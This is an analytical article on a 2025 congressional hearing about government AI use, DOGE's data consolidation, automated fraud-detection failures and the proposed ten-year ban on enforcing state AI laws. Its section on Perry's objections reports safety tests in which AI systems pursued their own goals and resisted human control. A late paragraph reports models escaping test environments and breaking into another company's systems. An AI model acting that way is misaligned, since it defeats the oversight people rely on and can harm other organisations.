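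Schneier told Frost that someone would have to find the data, learn who held it and take it back, and that work is unfinished. In November 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight was suing for records that might show whether a DOGE employee had taken a database of Social Security numbers (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database for every Social* (2026)), an allegation that remains unproven.

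### Should agencies share more data?

Miller thought the law restricted data sharing between agencies too much. She told Kweisi Mfume, a Maryland Democrat, that the Privacy Act of 1974, which she dated to 1972, was "exceptionally outdated". She said the act and a later law on computer matching prevented agencies from sharing data they needed to catch foreign criminals. She also thought the old protections achieved little, because "the bad guys have all our data". She wanted agencies to anonymise sensitive data and to check people's identity by their behaviour and location.

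Timmons, the South Carolina Republican, defended DOGE's work on payment data. He said DOGE had got agencies to record information in the same way, so that the government could track payments across departments. Software could then detect, for instance, a post office box in Eastern Europe that received 43 cheques a day. Mace complained that most agencies still swapped spreadsheets. The government's Do Not Pay service, which checks for people who should not receive federal money, returned its matches the next business day, while financial companies could flag fraud in milliseconds.

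Schneier saw the separation of records as a protection in itself, because keeping different data in different agencies under different rules limited what a thief could steal and what a government could do. When Trahan asked how officials might misuse detailed profiles of Americans, Schneier answered that they could choose whom to investigate. There are so many laws, he said, that a determined official could find an offence in almost anyone's records. He told Brown that the country needed to enforce its existing laws, which he said DOGE was bypassing, rather than pass new ones because of AI.

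Marwick and Chen added a practical reason for keeping records separate. People give the government honest answers partly because they expect it to use those answers for one purpose. If students thought a financial aid form might reach immigration officers, some would leave things out or not apply, so consolidation could make the data worse.

The law is less rigid than either side suggested. Marwick and Chen wrote that the Privacy Act expressly prohibits combining information that different agencies collected for different purposes, but the Act has many exceptions. Agencies may match records if they sign a written agreement and publish a notice, and they must generally verify a match before cutting anyone's benefits. These agreements can take a long time to complete, so Miller's complaint about delay is fair. Congress accepted part of that complaint in 2016, when it exempted inspectors general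 from the matching rules.

But her examples do little to show that privacy law was the obstacle. The Privacy Act protects only individuals, so it did not cover the company that applied for the same grant 13 times. Her argument that criminals already have the data is also weak, because an old breach does not contain this year's tax returns or let a thief alter a live record. Agencies can often catch fraud by comparing a few facts, such as a name and a date of death, without copying whole databases into one place.

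### When officials trust the computer

Schneier also worried that people would accept a machine's answers without checking them. Lee and Subramanyam, the Virginia Democrat, cited Michigan, where a state system had wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Lee said the state had refunded $21 million.

Both called the system AI, but it compared records using fixed rules rather than learning from data as today's AI does. It could treat a discrepancy or an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for a finding of fraud. A state review of about 40,000 cases that the system had decided alone between 2013 and 2015 found that 85% of the decisions were wrong. Where employees had taken some part, the error rate was still 44%.

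Schneier's British example, Horizon, was the accounting software that the Post Office used in its branches, and it was not AI either. Its faults produced false shortfalls in the accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch operators over them. Some killed themselves. For years, managers and courts trusted the software over the operators.

These cases are good evidence that officials may believe a computer even when its output ruins someone's life, though they show little about how often modern AI makes mistakes. Schneier argued that people make similar errors, but software can repeat them much faster.

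Modern AI probably did play a part in the third example. Garcia, the California Democrat, read from an article about the health department's *Make America Healthy Again* report, which cited at least seven sources that did not exist. Some of the report's web links contained a marker associated with OpenAI's tools. The White House blamed "formatting issues". Schneier told Garcia to "put the blame where it belongs", on whoever had failed to check the draft, as if an intern had written it.

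He suggested letting AI approve easy applications for benefits but never refuse any. People would decide every refusal and every difficult case, and would also review the approvals. If the system did well, an agency could gradually give it more responsibility.

The rule protects applicants from the worst kind of error, but reviewing every approval takes staff time, and a lighter review would let some fraud through. Human involvement also does not guarantee a careful decision, as Michigan's 44% error rate shows.

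When Mace asked Miller what one change she would make, Miller suggested using AI agents to review whether people on disability benefits still qualify. She said these reviews already saved $9 for every dollar spent, and that AI might at least double the return. Under Schneier's rule, an agent could confirm that someone still qualified, but only a person could stop the payments.

Pressley, the Massachusetts Democrat, went too far in saying that nothing prevented the health department from using AI to help decide who gets Medicaid. The budget office's memo M-25-21 required agencies to assess the effects of high-impact systems, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Marwick and Chen, who criticised DOGE throughout, thought this guidance well suited to the problem. But agencies can waive some requirements and largely check their own compliance. When Pressley asked who was responsible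 for preventing civil rights violations by AI across the executive branch, Schneier said he did not believe anyone was.

### Who should build the government's AI?

Schneier answered Mace by proposing a "public AI", a model that the government would build instead of buying from a company. He told Lynch that the country might need a model built on democratic values rather than corporate ones. He said that models were becoming cheaper to make and that more than a million were already free to download.

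Swiss public universities showed that a public model is possible when they released Apertus in September 2025. Public ownership would make an agency less dependent on a supplier, but it would not by itself make a model accurate or fair. An administration that bypassed privacy law could also misuse a model it owned, so Schneier's proposal would still need the controls he accused DOGE of removing.

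Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that the health department, the Treasury and the personnel office were using Grok to varying degrees. The Agriculture Department was sponsoring xAI's application for a high-level FedRAMP security authorisation. In February, more than 30 civic groups had asked the budget office for the third time to remove Grok from federal agencies because of its false and racist output.

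### Perry's objection to AI in nuclear and defence systems

Perry of Pennsylvania raised the sharpest Republican doubts about adoption. He wanted the United States to win the AI race, but he cited safety tests in which AI systems had sometimes pursued their own goals and resisted human control. Researchers still find such behaviour in some newer models in late 2026, and nobody has a reliable way to rule it out. Perry could not understand why the committee was encouraging agencies to use these systems in national defence and nuclear security before anyone had solved the problem. He also worried that models had learned from Chinese propaganda.

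Miller called this "a real concern". She said that the GAO and other bodies had published frameworks for responsible AI, and that agencies that followed them carefully would at least take the risks into account. Perry replied that before anyone gave AI the nuclear codes, he wanted to know that the system was right, not just that the risks had been considered.

Perry made the stronger argument in this exchange. An agency can use a framework to decide which questions to ask, but it cannot run a test that does not yet exist. But his example was extreme. No witness had proposed giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and in December 2024 Congress had made it US policy that AI should not weaken human control over decisions to use them. His objection is weaker against software that schedules repairs than against a system that selects targets.

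Military use of AI has since raised another concern, that people will act on wrong information. Wilkinson reported that in October 2026 two Democrats, Garcia and Raskin, asked the White House for a briefing on AI. As examples of AI misuse, they cited a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children and an incident in which the military prepared to intercept a misidentified ship. They said the second incident could have started a war with China.

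## The dispute over a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws

Republicans on the committee disagreed most openly about a clause in their party's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years. Higgins of Louisiana defended the moratorium at the hearing, while Greene of Georgia wanted it removed. The bill had passed the House on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214, and was then before the Senate.

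### What the clause barred

Under Section 43201 of the bill, no state or local government could enforce "any law or regulation" that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" in interstate commerce. The last term covered software that scores or classifies people to help make decisions about them. The clause therefore covered rules on hiring, housing and government benefits, not only chatbots, as the Washington Examiner reported in *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

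States could still enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, as well as general laws, such as those against fraud, that treated AI like other technology that did comparable work. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Republicans added an exemption for criminal penalties shortly before the House vote. That exemption would have protected a new Arizona law against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Biggs, the Arizona Republican, put that law into the hearing record, along with an article that he said showed states could regulate AI responsibly, though he did not mention the moratorium.

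The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million. According to Government Executive's *Reconciliation text includes $500 million for modernization and AI at Commerce* (2025), the department could use the money to replace old business systems and deploy AI. Thierer told Higgins that some members feared conflicting state laws would hinder this work. The connection is weak because states generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations, though their laws could raise its suppliers' costs.

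Senate procedure better explains the pairing. The Senate can pass a reconciliation bill by a simple majority, but senators can challenge any part of it that has little to do with the budget. Republicans therefore had a reason to attach the ban to some spending. The ban would have applied even to states that accepted none of the money.

Stansbury, the New Mexico Democrat, asked Thierer what the $500 million would buy. He said various Commerce programmes needed improvement, but that he did not know which systems the department would build or who had requested the money. He agreed that much of it would go to private contractors. Stansbury suspected the money and the ban would help the administration combine Americans' data, with Palantir as a likely contractor. But the bill's text limited the spending to Commerce's own systems.

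### The case for a national market

Higgins wanted to correct what he saw as a public misunderstanding of the ban. He said states could still debate and pass AI laws, and governors could still sign them. The federal government was only asking for a pause on enforcement, he said, because AI was by nature interstate commerce. Thierer agreed.

Higgins was right that the clause did not stop legislatures from voting on AI laws. But he spoke of "new AI laws", and the clause covered "any law or regulation", including existing ones. The Washington Examiner and the advocacy group Consumer Reports also read the clause as covering existing laws. A state could still have passed an AI law, but it could not have enforced it against companies until 2035, so for most purposes the clause would have banned such laws.

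Thierer had a stronger argument about the cost of complying with many different laws. A developer sells the same product across the country, and a "parochial patchwork" of rules would hurt small companies most because they have fewer lawyers. Shah also asked Congress to make it easier for young firms to deal with 50 states. Thierer said lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, and he wrote in his testimony that the vast majority were state bills.

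Most bills never become law, however. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, supports preemption, but its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counted 1,134 state bills in 2025, of which only 131 had become law. Those still average between two and three new laws per state, and they could conflict.

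In September, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, examined the patchwork argument and found that no single state was about to set policy for the whole country. Colorado had passed a sweeping law with many duties for developers, but other states had not followed, and Colorado's own leaders were considering changes. The researchers thought a ban on all state AI laws was probably unnecessary. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of AI models, which is a national industry.

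Thierer also cited the 1990s, when, he said, Congress and the Clinton administration created a lightly regulated national market for online business, without fifty "State Computer Commissions". He had worked with Congress on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, a moratorium much narrower than the 2025 clause. It stopped states from taxing internet access and from singling out online sales for special taxes, at first for only three years, and it let states that already taxed access continue. The American internet industry grew enormously even though states kept regulating the internet in other ways. California, for example, made companies tell people when hackers had stolen their data, and every other state eventually passed a similar law.

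### Where the $269 billion came from

Thierer told members that preemption would improve federal finances by up to $269 billion over ten years "by lowering procurement costs". His written statement, *Adam Thierer Congressional Testimony* (Thierer, 2025), attributes less than a quarter of that total to procurement and the rest to extra tax revenue.

Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, had published the estimate nine days before the hearing. In CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he calculated it as follows:

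1. Federal agencies spend about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or about $1.3 trillion over ten years.
2. Workers are about 25% more productive at tasks when AI helps them. If preemption increased contractors' use of AI by 20%, their overall productivity would rise by 5%.
3. A 5% saving on $1.3 trillion is $65 billion.
4. Goldman Sachs expected AI to add about 0.4 percentage points a year to economic growth. Wagener converted this into $120 billion of extra output a year, or $1.2 trillion over ten years. The government collects about 17% of national output in taxes, so it would gain $204 billion.

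Wagener gave no evidence for the 20% increase in AI use, and he assumed that contractors would pass all their savings on to the government. His largest error was in the last step, where he credited preemption with all the growth that Goldman Sachs had estimated would come from AI. He in effect assumed that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if states kept their laws. If preemption were responsible for a fifth of the growth, the tax gain would be about $41 billion and the total about $106 billion.

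He also made an error that understated the economic gain from AI. Extra growth compounds each year, so the gain would be much larger than $1.2 trillion if Goldman Sachs was right. That still would not show how much of the gain depended on preemption.

In November 2025 CCIA raised its estimate to $600 billion. The procurement saving fell to $39 billion because the group now assumed that AI made workers 15% more productive. The tax gain rose to $561 billion, based on a University of Pennsylvania forecast of AI's effect on the economy. CCIA again attributed the entire effect to preemption.

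### Greene and the Democrats object

Greene read the clause aloud while presiding over the hearing. She said she had not known it was in the bill when she voted for it, and had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security. She called it "a pause for 10 years in federalism", the division of power between Washington and the states. Any change by the Senate would send the bill back to the House, and she promised to vote against it if it still contained the moratorium. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so hers could decide the outcome.

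She then asked each witness whether they supported federalism, yes or no. Miller said yes. Shah said he supported states' rights but worried about small companies, and answered yes when she pressed him. Bajraktari replied that his background did not allow him to answer, which she took as a no. Thierer said yes, but called federalism "a two-sided coin" that also included protecting interstate commerce. Schneier first answered, "I think that provision is nutty." When she repeated the question, he said he supported federalism in general.

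Greene told Thierer that under the Constitution federalism had only one side, states' rights. That is wrong, because the Constitution also lets Congress regulate interstate commerce and override conflicting state laws. Congress could probably have imposed a moratorium, so the question was whether it should.

Greene then asked a more useful question, whether the witnesses could predict the future of AI in one, five or ten years. None could, and Schneier answered, "Not a chance." This uncertainty is a good argument against a ten-year ban, because states would have been unable to respond to harms that nobody had foreseen in 2025. It is also a reason for states not to write detailed rules too early, but a state can repeal a bad law by itself, while lifting the moratorium would have required another act of Congress. Greene's main example was jobs. She represented a manufacturing district and wanted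 Georgia to be able to protect its workers from being replaced by AI.

McGuire, the Virginia Republican, agreed with her. He said that "somehow we missed this" and hoped the Senate would fix it. Stansbury said she agreed with everything Greene had said about the clause on the House floor the day before, although the two seldom agreed.

Other Democrats argued that the ban would leave people without protection. Wesley Bell of Missouri noted that the administration had already repealed federal safeguards and that House Republicans now wanted to disable state ones. This was the strongest objection at the hearing, since the bill contained no national rules to replace the state laws. Pressley of Massachusetts said Republicans were offering Americans as "guinea pigs" for corporate experiments. She submitted a letter in which a technology committee of her state's legislature opposed the clause.

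Lee, the Pennsylvania Democrat, cited SafeRent, a company whose software allegedly gave Black and Hispanic tenants lower scores than white ones. This example supports her case less well, because the tenants accused SafeRent of violating the federal Fair Housing Act, which the moratorium would not have affected. But the moratorium would probably have prevented a state from enforcing a rule that required companies to test such software for bias before using it.

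### Who had noticed the clause?

Greene said nobody she knew of in either party had raised the clause while the House considered the bill. Min, the California Democrat, said someone had slipped it into the bill "in the dark at night".

Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat, corrected the record at the end of the hearing. She sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which had spent 26 hours debating and amending its part of the bill. Several Democrats had criticised the clause there and proposed an amendment to remove it. She entered the results of the vote on that amendment into the record.

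The Associated Press had also reported on the clause on May 16, six days before the House vote, in *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). Greene may well have been telling the truth about what she knew, but she could have learned of the clause before the vote. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, pointed out that Republicans had once insisted on 72 hours to read every bill.

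### The Senate votes 99 to 1

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced a nearly identical ban. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed the ban, pointed out that he had dropped the exemption for criminal laws. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, raised concerns about Cruz's text. He then tied the ban more closely to federal money for broadband.

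People disagreed about how much federal funding a state would risk under the new wording if it regulated AI. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the state would lose access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, which was separate from the Commerce Department's $500 million. The Center for American Progress argued that the wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion federal broadband programme at risk.

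PBS reported that most Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had written to Congress to oppose the ban. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also asked senators to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a weaker version but then abandoned the deal. She said in a statement to MeriTalk that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and online privacy.

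Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the clause was certain to fail. Axios (2025) had reported that the moratorium was already struggling for support, partly because some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws.

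The House approved the Senate's version on July 3 by 218 votes to 214, Inside Privacy reported, and Trump signed it the next day. Greene voted yes, which was consistent with her promise because the bill no longer contained the clause.

### Preemption since the hearing

Supporters tried again in late 2025, when Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce backed a new moratorium, either in the annual defence bill or by executive order, according to S&P Global (2025). Congress left it out of the defence bill.

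On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order puts pressure on states, but a president cannot repeal their laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) described the administration's next two steps. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that the commission had no such power.

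The Justice Department and Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, the broadest in the country, but the state weakened it before a court could decide. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice and, according to the privacy group, drops many safety and testing requirements. The administration therefore did not win a ruling that it could override a state AI law.

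In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a compromise draft bill that would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. This was not a simple reversal of her position, because the draft also set federal rules and, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) noted, applied only to state laws on AI development.

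They introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. In September, Trahan and Obernolte joined eight other members in urging House leaders to act quickly on AI legislation. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) linked the appeal to reports of AI models escaping their test environments, including an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

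Congress had passed no general preemption law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, though they think a federal standard is possible. On November 19 Trahan proposed making the FRONTIER Act a "floor" that would replace weaker state protections and let states keep stronger ones. That would meet Bell's objection that the 2025 moratorium left nothing in place of state law, but it would do less for companies that want a single set of rules. It could also be difficult to decide whether a state law is stronger when it is stricter than the federal rules on audits but weaker on reporting.
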